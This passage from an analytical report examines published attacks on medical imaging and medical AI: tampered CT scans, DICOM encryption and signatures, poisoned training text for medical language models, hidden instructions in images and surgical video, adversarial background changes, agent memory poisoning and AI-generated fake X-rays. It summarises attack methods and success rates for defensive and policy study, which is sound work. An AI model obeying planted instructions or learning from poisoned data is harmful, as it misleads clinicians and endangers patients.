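Some errors in Li and colleagues' test would be easy to reduce. Their detector nearly always gave altered scans a higher suspicion score than genuine ones, but the cut-off for calling a scan altered was wrong for some generators. A hospital could choose a better cut-off using its own genuine scans, much as Zingarini and colleagues did.

False alarms would remain a problem for routine use. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the hospital in the earlier example would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms a year, perhaps to find a handful of altered scans. A detector as good as TruFor would be much more useful to an insurer's fraud department. If the department checked 1,000 suspicious claims and 100 contained altered scans, the detector would catch at least 89 of those and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900.

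These estimates assume that the forger isn't trying to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues' success in breaking published defences is a reason to expect worse results once forgers try, and Zingarini and colleagues invited others to try to fool the detectors. In 2026, Li and colleagues still listed tests in clinical conditions as future work.

The release helped defence research, but the code and the tampered scans helped in different ways. Solaiyappan and Wen needed only the scans, and most detector tests could have used them without the code. Zingarini and colleagues needed to know how the network worked because they wanted thousands of new forgeries. Publishing the scans was also less risky than publishing the code, since a forger can't easily use someone else's altered scan to support a false claim.

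### Encryption and signatures before and after 2019

Mirsky and colleagues recommended two main technical fixes, encrypted transmission and digital signatures, both of which had been in the DICOM standard for nearly twenty years. Encryption stops an intruder on the network from reading scans in transit or changing them unnoticed. Signatures would also reveal changes made to scans in the archive, which encrypted transmission would not.

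Specialists also knew that hospitals neglected security. Health Imaging's *How Secure Is That Scanner?* describes a survey that Mark Stites and Oleg Pianykh published in 2016. They found that 346 of 1,335 DICOM servers in the United States, or 26 percent, were open to outsiders. Pianykh had tested the security of radiology systems three years in a row and seen no improvement.

The hospital test gave another example of the same neglect. When Mirsky and colleagues asked the PACS supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations worldwide, about encryption, it said its hospitals didn't enable encryption because "it is not common practice". Older scanners and databases often couldn't handle encrypted images. Fotios Chantzis, a security engineer at the Mayo Clinic, told Zetter that many hospitals still assumed nobody outside could reach their internal networks. Suzanne Schwartz of the FDA told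 her that many hospitals lacked the money for more secure equipment, or had 20-year-old systems that couldn't support it.

Mirsky told JD Supra that many companies' devices already supported signatures and that hospitals should switch the feature on. This looks too optimistic, since Eichelberg and colleagues found a year later that very few scanners supported signatures. Mirsky and colleagues had also written in their paper that they had never seen signatures in use in a PACS.

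Radiologists took notice of the demonstrations. In 2020 the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published *DICOM images have been hacked! Now what?*, a review by Desjardins, Mirsky and colleagues that called for securing scans against tampering. Its co-authors included Markel Picado Ortiz, who had hidden a program in a DICOM file the year before. According to Radiology Business, the review advised radiologists to encrypt or anonymise images on laptops and discs and, if they suspected tampering, to check whether the findings made sense given earlier scans and the patient's history. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* (2020) reported that the review also proposed steps for manufacturers.

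Five years later, encryption was part of the profession's official advice in the United States. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) endorsed a white paper by Chen, Desjardins and colleagues (2025), *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats*. The white paper treats data encryption and backups as necessary and replaces a set of recommendations from 2019, according to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*. Four of its authors presented the guidelines at SIIM's annual meeting in 2026.

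Fear of altered scans doesn't seem to have been the main reason for the new guidelines. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), which reported on the meeting, cited 460 ransomware attacks on US healthcare organisations in 2025. Ransomware can shut down a radiology department, so hospitals have a reason to pay to prevent it. But experts at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology did discuss AI that fabricates convincing medical images, according to MedicalExpo e-Magazine, and digital watermarks as a possible protection. A watermark is a hidden signal in the image that tampering damages. Mirsky and colleagues had considered watermarks in 2019 but found no medical products that used them, perhaps because they add noise to the image.

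There seems to be no recent count of the hospitals that follow the advice to encrypt or sign their scans. A count based on settings could be too high, since the hospital in Mirsky's test had switched encryption on but its scans were not encrypted. Old equipment is still an obstacle. Hardner (2026) reports that the white paper gives the average life of a scanner as seven to ten years, and quotes an industry source who has seen some imaging machines last about 20. Even if every hospital had required new scanners to sign their scans after CT-GAN appeared, many scanners that don't would still be in use in 2026.

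Signatures also do little good until most scanners add them. A fraudster can delete the signature from an altered scan, and an insurer used to unsigned scans won't find this suspicious. Once nearly all scans are signed, the insurer can refuse those that aren't. Until then, hospitals that pay for signatures get only part of the benefit, mainly protection for scans that stay within the hospital. A regulator or a large group of buyers could solve this by requiring signatures from everyone. Newspaper coverage can only encourage such a requirement.

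Without figures from before and after 2019, we can't measure how much CT-GAN's publicity sped up the adoption of encryption or digital signatures. Hospitals would have had reasons to adopt encryption anyway, because it also protects patients' privacy. Wider use of signatures would be better evidence of CT-GAN's influence, since their main purpose is to reveal changes, but there is little public sign that they have spread. The publicity probably made radiologists more aware of tampering and did much less to change their equipment. Any effect it had came mainly from the reader study and the hospital video, which the researchers could have published without the code.

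## Poisoned training data and hidden instructions in medical AI

A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a scan since it left the scanner, but it can't show whether the AI reading the scan was trained on false information. A signature also can't stop an attacker from hiding an instruction in the text that accompanies a genuine scan. Both attacks matter more now that developers build medical AI on language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and take instructions in words.

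### False articles in the training text

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, and nobody checks all of it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested how much false text it takes to do harm, using the Pile, a public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had the language model GPT-3.5 write false articles about them. They replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the genuine text on one of the three fields with these articles. Models trained on the altered collection gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the false articles didn't cover.

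The team then tried smaller amounts, in one experiment replacing only 0.001 percent of the training text, one million of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with misinformation about vaccines. Tangermann reported in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that harmful content rose by 4.8 percent. TechSpot instead reports that over 7 percent of answers at this level contained wrong information. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the false articles, because a model trained on genuine text also makes mistakes.

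The 2,000 false articles in the vaccine experiment cost $5 to generate. The researchers estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a much larger model, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. These figures cover only the writing. The team altered its own copy of the training text, whereas a real attacker would have to put the articles online, hope that developers collected them and didn't filter them out, and wait for the next model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the senior researcher works, describes the targets as popular models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This is misleading, since the researchers only estimated what an attack on LLaMA 2 would take, and nobody outside OpenAI can change the data GPT-4 was trained on.

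The poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on five standard medical tests, probably because such tests measure general medical knowledge. If 10 of 1,000 questions concern vaccines and poisoning makes the model get one more of them wrong, its score falls by a tenth of a percentage point. To detect the poisoning, a tester would have to ask many questions about the poisoned topic, but wouldn't know which topic the attacker had chosen. Further training and more careful prompts didn't undo the damage.

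### A program that checks the answers

Alber and colleagues also built a defence. Their program picks out the medical terms in a model's answer and checks the claims against a knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships such as which drug treats which disease. It works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, so a hospital could use it without waiting for the model's developer. The group put it online as nyuolab's *Simple Algorithm to Validate Medical LLM Outputs Using Knowledge Graphs*.

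In the team's tests, the program caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. About 19 of every 100 passages it flagged were harmless, according to the precision figure in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in a hospital, where harmful passages should be rarer. If half the test passages were harmful, the program wrongly flagged about 21 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, if a hospital's model produced 10,000 passages and 100 were harmful, the program would catch about 92 of the harmful ones and raise about 2,090 false alarms. The program might still be practical for a few high-risk subjects.

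Attackers can also read the code, and could write misinformation about things the knowledge graph doesn't cover, such as a new drug. Even so, this publication probably helped defenders more than attackers. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* had already described poisoning in clinical language models. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) had shown in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* that someone could plant false medical facts directly in a finished model. Attackers mainly learned from Alber and colleagues how few articles they might need, while defenders learned that their usual tests could miss the damage and got a tool that also catches errors from misinformation already on the internet.

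The warning reached people outside computer science. In March 2025 AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarised the study. A 2026 article for health systems, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommends testing models with deliberate misinformation and checking their answers against biomedical databases. Neither source shows how many hospitals do this.

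### Hidden instructions in cancer images

An attacker who wants to poison a model has to gain access to its training data long before the model is used on patients. Prompt injection works while the model is in use, because a language model receives the user's request together with the material to be analysed and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from instructions contained in that material.

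In their cancer-image study, Clusmann and colleagues used images from 18 patients, three for each of six imaging types, including CT, MRI and ultrasound. They gave each model every query three times, with and without the instruction to report a healthy organ, and a doctor checked whether the answer mentioned the lesion.

| Model | Lesions missed without the attack | Lesions missed with it |
|---|---|---|
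| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Sometimes a model reported no disease but added that it had ignored the disease as instructed. The researchers counted such answers as harmless, since they would alert a doctor. The figures are only a rough guide to the risk in a hospital, because the models saw single images instead of full scans and a medical product would probably give them more detailed instructions.

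The team also tried three defences: reminding the model to behave ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for manipulation, and combining the two. None worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut the attack's success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, which would still put patients at serious risk.

Clusmann and colleagues acknowledged that others had already described prompt injection in general. Anyone who knew the idea could have written a similar instruction in a minute, so printing the wording gave attackers little. The measurements were more useful to hospitals deciding whether to let such a model read scans without a doctor checking. The article doesn't mention warning the models' developers before publication. Advance notice would have given them a chance to check the results and tell their medical customers, even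 if it might not have produced a fix.

### Whether newer models resist

No one seems to have published a repeat of the original cancer-image test on current models. The closest follow-up is the 2026 study of surgical video by Zhang and colleagues, who include two members of Clusmann's team. They used 100 clips and tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a sponge left in the patient. The table gives the share of correct answers without an attack, with false text alongside the video, and with false text shown in the picture throughout the clip.

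| Model | No attack | Text alongside | Text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Google's newer model resisted better than its older one and sometimes warned that something in the video looked inconsistent, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy. All four models are now out of date, so the study doesn't establish how well the latest ones resist.

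Asking a model to reason step by step didn't reliably help. In one test with bleeding patients, it raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42 to 67 percent but lowered the OpenAI model's from 50 to 37 percent. The planted text also corrupted the earlier steps, including judgments of how fast the blood was flowing.

Models giving medical advice without images were also vulnerable. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and commercial models. Their attacks succeeded in 94.4 percent of trials, including some in which the models recommended drugs known to harm a fetus.

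### Changes in the background of a scan

A third publication, *When Background Matters* (Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), combined features of adversarial examples with an attack on vision-language models. It described MedFocusLeak, a program that makes small changes to the background of an image and leaves the diseased part alone. The changes draw the model's attention away from the disease and towards a false but plausible diagnosis. The attacker computes them on public models and relies on them to work on the real target as well.

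The researchers tested it on 1,000 medical images and six models. They had GPT-4 rate how far each attack changed the model's findings, and combined its ratings with a measure of how closely each altered image resembled the original. A higher score means a better attack, but a score of 0.41 doesn't mean that 41 percent of diagnoses were wrong.

| Target model | How users get it | Best earlier attack | MedFocusLeak |
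|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL | Download | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Download | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Download | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Download | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hosted by Google | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | Hosted by OpenAI | 0.33 | 0.41 |

Ghosh and colleagues write that their attack, MedFocusLeak, nearly doubled the best earlier score against GPT-5, which they give as 0.225. But their table gives 0.33 for an older attack, so the improvement was only about a quarter. Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) reported in *SPARTA* that another such attack had a 67 percent success rate against three medical models, compared with 62 percent for an earlier method. An attacker who could adapt published methods therefore already had much of what MedFocusLeak offers.

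The altered images were also less convincing than the paper's conclusion suggests. Ghosh and colleagues say the attack can deceive human experts, but three medical interns gave the images an average quality score of 3.5 out of 5. A score of 3 meant the changes were noticeable but a doctor could still interpret the image, and 5 meant there was no visible difference. A busy doctor might well overlook the changes, but the disease would still be visible, so a doctor who examined the image could catch the model's mistake.

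### Testing the ethics statement

In their ethics statement, Ghosh and colleagues admit that someone could use their method to produce "plausible but dangerously incorrect clinical diagnoses". They say they are releasing their source code publicly to expose such weaknesses "before they can be maliciously exploited".

Public release doesn't give defenders the head start that this justification requires, because attackers can download the code on the same day. The paper doesn't mention warning anyone first. The researchers had tested six named models and could easily have written to the developers, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the inventors of the defences they broke.

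The paper doesn't offer a new defence either, but existing methods of cleaning up images cut GPT-4's rating of the attack from 0.75 to about 0.51 for Qwen and from 0.68 to about 0.32 for BioMedLlama. Ghosh and colleagues emphasise that MedFocusLeak still did better than a rival attack, but a hospital might care more that simple filters weakened it so much. However, an attacker who knew about a filter could alter images in ways that survive it, as happened with many defences for ordinary image classifiers.

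The models' developers are best placed to use the code, since they can test new versions with it or train them on altered images. Researchers can use it to develop filters and to check the paper's claims, which is more worthwhile because the scores conflict. Most hospitals can't retrain a model, but one with machine-learning staff could test whether a filter protects the model. An attacker would need similar skills and a way to alter the images before they reach the model. The code would help someone who has that access but couldn't have written the program alone.

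The ethics statement gives a decent reason to publish the finding and let defence researchers have the code, but a weaker reason to release the code to everyone at once. Clusmann and colleagues gave a similar reason for printing their prompts, which needed far less justification.

### Publishing an attack with or without a defence

The differences between the three publications show why it matters whether researchers include a defence.

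| Publication | What attackers get | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues | Evidence that very little false text is enough, and what it costs to write | A working program for checking answers, and a warning about standard tests |
| Clusmann and colleagues | The wording of the instructions | Material for testing models, and results for three defences that mostly failed |
| Ghosh and colleagues | A program for altering images, as announced in the paper | The same program for testing, and results for existing filters |

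When a paper includes a defence against the attack it describes, hospitals don't have to wait for someone to invent one. Including a defence also makes researchers consider who could use it. Alber and colleagues' program doesn't require the cooperation of OpenAI or Google, whereas a hospital without unusual expertise can do little with the MedFocusLeak code.

But a defence published with an attack can be as weak as those that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and other researchers can supply one later. In 2025 a group published MINJA, an attack that plants false entries in the memory of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks and stores notes on earlier ones. Under ideal conditions for the attacker, it succeeded about 70 percent of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) tested such attacks on agents that handle health records and proposed two defences.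 The attack became much less effective when the agent's memory already contained genuine entries, as it usually would in a hospital. The follow-up therefore helped defenders by offering protection and by showing that the danger was smaller than the original figure suggested.

Defending a model can make it perform worse. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) protect a model by showing it invented examples of how to respond, but they had to look for a compromise between security and performance. Before accepting such a defence, a hospital would want to know how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary patients.

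### Hosted and installed models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and hospitals send it their images. If the developer finds a fix, the developer can protect every customer at once, much as St. Jude's patch reached nearly every transmitter. A hospital that runs its own copy has to learn that a better version exists, test it and install it. If the hospital downloaded the model for free, the developer may not know the hospital uses it.

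Delivering a fix quickly is of little use if the fix doesn't work well. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor in the surgical tests, but planted text still misled it often. Developers can also block a risky use altogether. In 2024 Clusmann and colleagues had to leave Gemini 1.5 out of their main comparison because Google's safeguards prevented it from analysing radiology images. The block protected patients from this attack, but it also denied them any benefit from the model's analysis.

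Developers of hosted models offer versions that don't change, so that customers' products keep working in the same way. Clusmann and colleagues tested versions of this kind, such as the GPT-4o of 13 May 2024. A company that builds medical software on one of these won't get later improvements until it switches to a newer version, and it should retest its product first. A hospital may therefore wait almost as long for a fix as it would with installed software.

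Hosting the model lets the developer limit and record what users send, which can expose an attacker who experiments on it. These controls are less useful against MedFocusLeak, because the attacker can prepare the image on public models and may not need to query the target. The developer might see nothing suspicious until the altered scan is submitted under a patient's name.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises hospitals to check where outside documents come from and to isolate them from other systems. It says hidden instructions are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for tools that look up documents or act on a user's behalf. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that a human expert check highly critical decisions.

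Poisoned training data would be hard to fix quickly even in a hosted model. The developer would have to find perhaps a few thousand false articles among many millions of documents, remove them and retrain the model. In the meantime, the developer or the hospital could screen the model's answers with a program like the one by Alber and colleagues, if someone had time to deal with the false alarms.

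## Fake X-rays from public image generators

When CT-GAN appeared in 2019, making a convincing fake scan required a trained neural network and some knowledge of machine learning. By 2025, anyone could ask ChatGPT for an X-ray of a broken hand. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and his colleagues tested whether such images deceive radiologists and published the results in *Radiology* in March 2026.

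### How radiologists and AI models did

Seventeen radiologists from six countries took part in the study, according to its abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints. They first looked at 154 X-rays of various body parts, half of them genuine and half generated by GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. Without knowing the study's purpose, they rated the quality of each image and gave a diagnosis. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

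Seven of the 17 readers, or 41 percent, said that some of the images were AI-generated. This widely reported figure is a share of readers, not of images. The other ten went through a set that was half fake without remarking on it. A single fake among a day's genuine X-rays would be even easier to miss.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the fakes and asked them to sort the images. The radiologists got 75 percent right on average. They also sorted 110 chest X-rays, half of them made by RoentGen, and got 70 percent right. RoentGen is a Stanford model, first described publicly in 2022, that makes chest X-rays from a written description.

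Individual readers scored from 58 to 92 percent on the ChatGPT images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the publisher, RSNA. The release also gives a range of 62 to 78 percent for RoentGen images, but the abstract reports these numbers as the confidence interval for the average, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that one in five of the AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If he meant the ChatGPT images, the radiologists who had been warned caught about 80 percent of the fakes. Since their overall accuracy was 75 percent, that would mean they also called about 30 percent of the genuine X-rays fake. If an insurer asked them to check 1,000 X-rays, 10 of them fake, then at those rates they would catch about eight fakes and wrongly flag about 297 X-rays from honest claimants.

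Years of experience made no difference to the scores, although specialists in bones and joints did better than other radiologists. The urgent-care journal JUCM reported that the readers' diagnoses were about 92 percent accurate on both real and fake images. Recognising a disease and recognising a fake seem to be separate skills. *When expertise fails* describes a similar result with an AI-made picture of vitiligo, a skin disease. Experienced dermatologists spotted the fake less often than trainees, but once they knew it was fake, they could readily name features that were biologically wrong. That study used only one picture, so it supports the idea that the skills are separate but doesn't establish it.

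Four AI models did the same sorting task. On the ChatGPT images, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time and GPT-5 83 percent, compared with 59 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 56 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the RoentGen images, the four ranged from 52 to 89 percent. The OpenAI models may have had an advantage on images from OpenAI's own generator, and someone checking a suspicious X-ray usually won't know which generator might have made it.

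### Starting from a real X-ray

Tordjman's team tested images from 2025. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer generators from OpenAI and Google. The team made fake chest X-rays showing one of four conditions, such as a collapsed lung or pneumonia. They made half of the fakes from a written description alone. For the rest, they also gave the generator a real X-ray of a healthy person of the same sex and similar age, and asked it to add the condition.

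Four radiologists then judged the images one at a time. They caught 45 percent of the fakes overall, far fewer than in Tordjman's study, but they were also much less suspicious and accepted 92.4 percent of the genuine X-rays. The last column of the table accounts for this by averaging the shares of fakes caught and genuine images accepted. Guessing would score 50 percent. The 80 percent figure for GPT-4o is the estimate from Tordjman's remark.

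| Generator and starting point | Fakes caught | Average with genuine images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, description only | about 80% | 75% |
| Google's newer model, description only | 63.5% | 78% |
| OpenAI's newer model, description only | 48.7% | 71% |
| Google's newer model, real X-ray | 37.8% | 65% |
| OpenAI's newer model, real X-ray | 30.2% | 61% |

Newer generators working from a description were not clearly better than GPT-4o at deceiving radiologists. Starting from a real X-ray made much more difference than using a newer generator, presumably because the generator could keep the real patient's ribs, lung texture and image noise. The two studies are only roughly comparable because they used different readers and body parts, and 80 percent of the images in the second were fake.

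The readers also varied enormously. Of the 320 fakes that OpenAI's model made from real X-rays, one radiologist caught 15 and another caught 146.

Wang and colleagues then showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed, each next to a genuine X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was fake. This time the radiologists identified 79 percent of the OpenAI fakes and 84 percent of the Google ones, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the fakes contained visible flaws. But a claims reviewer won't normally have such a pair to compare, or know that one of the images is fake.

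Wang and colleagues warn that a person can feign an illness by using an image generator to alter their own normal chest X-ray. An insurer who compared the fake with the claimant's earlier images might find the same anatomy and be reassured.

### A picture or a patient's record

Tordjman warned of fraudulent lawsuits over invented fractures and of hackers who might insert false images into hospital records. Image generators have made such fraud much easier but have hardly changed how difficult it is to insert images into hospital records.

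A fake X-ray is enough on its own when the person who benefits from it also submits it. That person could be making a false insurance claim, suing over an injury or applying for a disability certificate. They could also be a patient with Munchausen syndrome, who feigns illness to get medical care, or a researcher who invents patients for a study.

The people who judge these pictures are often not radiologists. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on photographs like those used in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars and spoiled food. Participants were right 64.8 percent of the time, and did no better than chance on images from the two strongest generators. Four AI models never labeled a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 percent of the images from one of those generators. Claims staff would probably find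 X-rays at least as hard to judge, because most people are less familiar with X-rays than with damaged cars.

Journals can't rely on software to catch fake research images either. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a detector trained on scientific figures from one generator recognised 97.57 percent of that generator's figures but only 28.40 percent of another's.

To get someone else misdiagnosed, an attacker still has to put the fake image into that person's record, which takes a PACS login, a break-in or a chance to swap a disc. The generators in Wang's study produced ordinary image files, so the attacker would also have to convert the image to DICOM and fill in a header that matched the patient.

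Insurers can protect themselves by getting the X-ray directly from the hospital's archive instead of from the claimant. A homemade fake is then useless, and the fraudster needs access to the hospital. In a lawsuit, the other side could ask for the hospital's original or for a new examination. These checks would stop a claimant working alone, however good the fake looked, but they would not expose a clinic that took part in the fraud.

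### What was already public

Researchers had shown that synthetic medical images could deceive experts well before ChatGPT could generate images. In a 2021 study, *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis*, ten readers correctly classified 59.4 percent of CT images as real or GAN-generated. In *Image Turing test and its applications on synthetic chest radiographs*, six readers averaged 67 and 70 percent in two tests on chest X-rays. A review, *The Role of Synthetic Data and Generative AI in Breast Imaging*, cites a study in which only one of 117 readers could reliably tell synthetic mammograms from real ones.

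These scores are mostly lower than the 75 percent that Tordjman's readers achieved. The tests differed too much for a strict comparison, but ChatGPT's X-rays don't seem to have been more convincing than the older specialised fakes, though they were far easier to make. The network that produced the synthetic mammograms was trained on images from more than 90,000 patients, whereas a ChatGPT user types a sentence. According to RSNA (2026), an editorial that accompanied Tordjman's paper also made the point that people could fabricate images before, but generative AI has made this possible for more people.

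Specialised medical generators have multiplied too. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) describes a collection of fakes from twelve models across six types of imaging. Li and colleagues assembled 75,990 images to test CT detectors, including fakes from ten models. A forger can therefore choose among several kinds of material, which require different levels of skill.

| Kind of material | Examples already in use | What the user still needs |
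|---|---|---|
| General image generators | Those tested by Tordjman's team and by Wang and colleagues | A description, and for better results a real X-ray |
| Medical image generators | RoentGen, and the models behind the two collections of fakes | Usually some skill in installing and running a model |
| Software libraries for computing adversarial examples | The one that Finlayson's team used in 2018 | Programming skill, and a way to alter an image before the AI reads it |
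| Open diagnostic models, useful as substitutes for a hidden target | The trained models that Bortsova's team released | Programming skill, and a target similar enough for the attack to transfer |

The literature on how to mislead diagnostic models is also large. Dong and colleagues charted publications per year up to September 2024 and wrote that a considerable number of new attack and defence methods appear every year. At least four surveys came before theirs. Their chart counts attack and defence papers together, so it doesn't show how many would help an attacker. The number of papers is a poor measure of danger anyway, because an attacker needs only one method that works.

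The companies behind general-purpose image generators could refuse to make X-rays. They evidently weren't doing so consistently, since Wang and colleagues obtained 1,280 fakes from OpenAI's and Google's models through the standard programming interfaces. Refusing would stop some casual fraudsters, but it wouldn't affect models that people run on their own computers. It would also block good uses. The breast-imaging review mentions a randomised study in which radiology residents improved after practising on AI-made mammograms.

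### What a new paper adds

Someone who already knows how to use an image generator gains almost no skill from Tordjman's paper. If 95 of the 100 would-be attackers in the earlier invented model could already make a passable X-ray, the paper could enable at most five more. Even if it enabled all five, defenders would only have to stop 5 of every 100 attempts to offset the increase.

But some potential fraudsters presumably hadn't known that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. According to Blum's *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, 76 percent of the radiologists in the study hadn't known either. The study showed that it could be done and that most experts wouldn't notice, and general newspapers repeated this, including The Straits Times in *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. A novice could have made the same picture at home, but couldn't have found out how 17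 radiologists would react to it. The publicity may therefore have increased the number of people who try, which the model leaves out.

Even so, the people who check X-rays probably needed the news more than attackers did, since someone looking for a way to fake an injury in 2026 is unlikely to overlook the best-known AI product in the world. An insurer that learns of the problem can start asking hospitals for originals without waiting for new technology.

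An experienced forger would learn more from Wang and colleagues. They measured how much it helps to start from a real X-ray, and put their prompts and settings in a supplement so that others could check the work. The prompts give a forger little help, since anyone able to describe a disease could write similar ones. The measurement is more useful, although a forger who had a real X-ray might well have tried starting from one anyway. Insurers and hospitals learned that familiar anatomy doesn't prove an image is genuine, and that results from fakes made with text alone understate their risk.

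### The published signs of fakery

Tordjman and colleagues also listed signs that an X-ray is fake. Bones are too smooth, spines too straight and lungs too symmetrical. Fractures look unusually clean and often cross only one side of the bone. The team put some of its real and fake images online with a quiz, so that doctors can practise telling them apart.

Forgers can also take the quiz, learn the signs, discard the fakes that show them, and submit the best of the rest. This takes a little patience but no technical skill. The signs will therefore work better against careless forgers than careful ones, and better on fakes made before the list came out. It would hardly have been possible to teach the list to thousands of radiologists and keep it from forgers.

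The company AI or Not also used the published images to test its detector. In May 2026 it announced that the detector had caught every fake in the set, with an overall accuracy of 95 percent (AI or Not, 2026). If half of the set was genuine, the detector wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real X-rays. The company was testing its own product, and the fakes all came from a single generator that was already out of date. Other detectors have done badly on unfamiliar generators, so insurers should want to see results on newer fakes before they buy this one.

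### Whether training lasts

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether radiologists who learn to spot one generator's fake X-rays can also spot those from a newer generator. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of images and from people without medical training.

People get better at spotting synthetic images with practice. Nine cardiologists in *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* did no better than guessing on synthetic heart scans at first, and about 20 percent better on their second attempt. None had heard of GANs beforehand. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a short training session raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage points, but participants became worse at recognising real faces as they got better at spotting fake ones. Making radiologists more suspicious would be a poor result, because they may already reject too many genuine images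 when they know fakes are present.

Good training can avoid this. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with many examples. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72 percent, mainly because they rejected fewer real photographs. The lesson warned against relying too much on any single sign, which may have helped. The researchers tested the analysts straight afterwards and did not measure how long the improvement lasted.

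In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained and tested 524 people on faces from five generators, from older GANs to GPT-5. Five months later, 342 of them took another test, and their accuracy had not declined significantly.

The lessons may not stay useful, because training on a particular generator's faults usually worked better than general training, and the faults changed from one generator to the next. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each generator. Malformed teeth appeared in pictures from all three GANs but in none from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5, so someone who had learned to look for them would have found none in the newer images. Overly smooth skin appeared in more than half of the Stable Diffusion pictures and in at most a fifth of those from GPT-5. Images from the newer generators were not always harder to detect, but they called for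 different training.

Tordjman's quiz teaches people to spot the faults in GPT-4o's fake X-rays. Some of these faults may persist in later models. A researcher could test this by training one group of radiologists on the quiz, leaving another untrained, and showing both groups Wang and colleagues' newer fakes. If the trained group did no better, someone would have to keep making and publishing new quiz images for each major generator.

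## Attacks before and after software flaws are published

No one seems to have counted attacks on medical imaging AI before and after an attack method was published. Researchers have done this for ordinary software, where public databases record when each flaw became known and security products log attempts to exploit it. Their results give some idea of how many attackers know about a flaw before it is published, how many start using it afterward, and how quickly defenders react.

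### What attackers do once a flaw is public

A zero-day attack uses a flaw that nobody has publicly disclosed. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for such attacks in data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They started with flaws that had since become public, identified malicious files that exploited them, and checked when those files had first appeared on a computer. If a file had appeared before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had already known about the flaw.

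They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as zero-days. Attackers had been using them for 312 days on average before disclosure, but 15 of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

Attackers may already know about a flaw, but that can still be a poor reason to publish it. In these cases a few attackers knew, and after disclosure, attacks came from what was probably a much larger group, who could reuse a method they hadn't found themselves. This larger group is in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

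The size of the increase is less certain. Bilge and Dumitras counted distinct malicious files, some of which may have been repackaged copies of the same attack, though they doubted that repackaging could explain the whole rise. They also had no comparison group. Manufacturers sometimes learn about a flaw because attacks on it are spreading, so some of the growth might have happened without disclosure.

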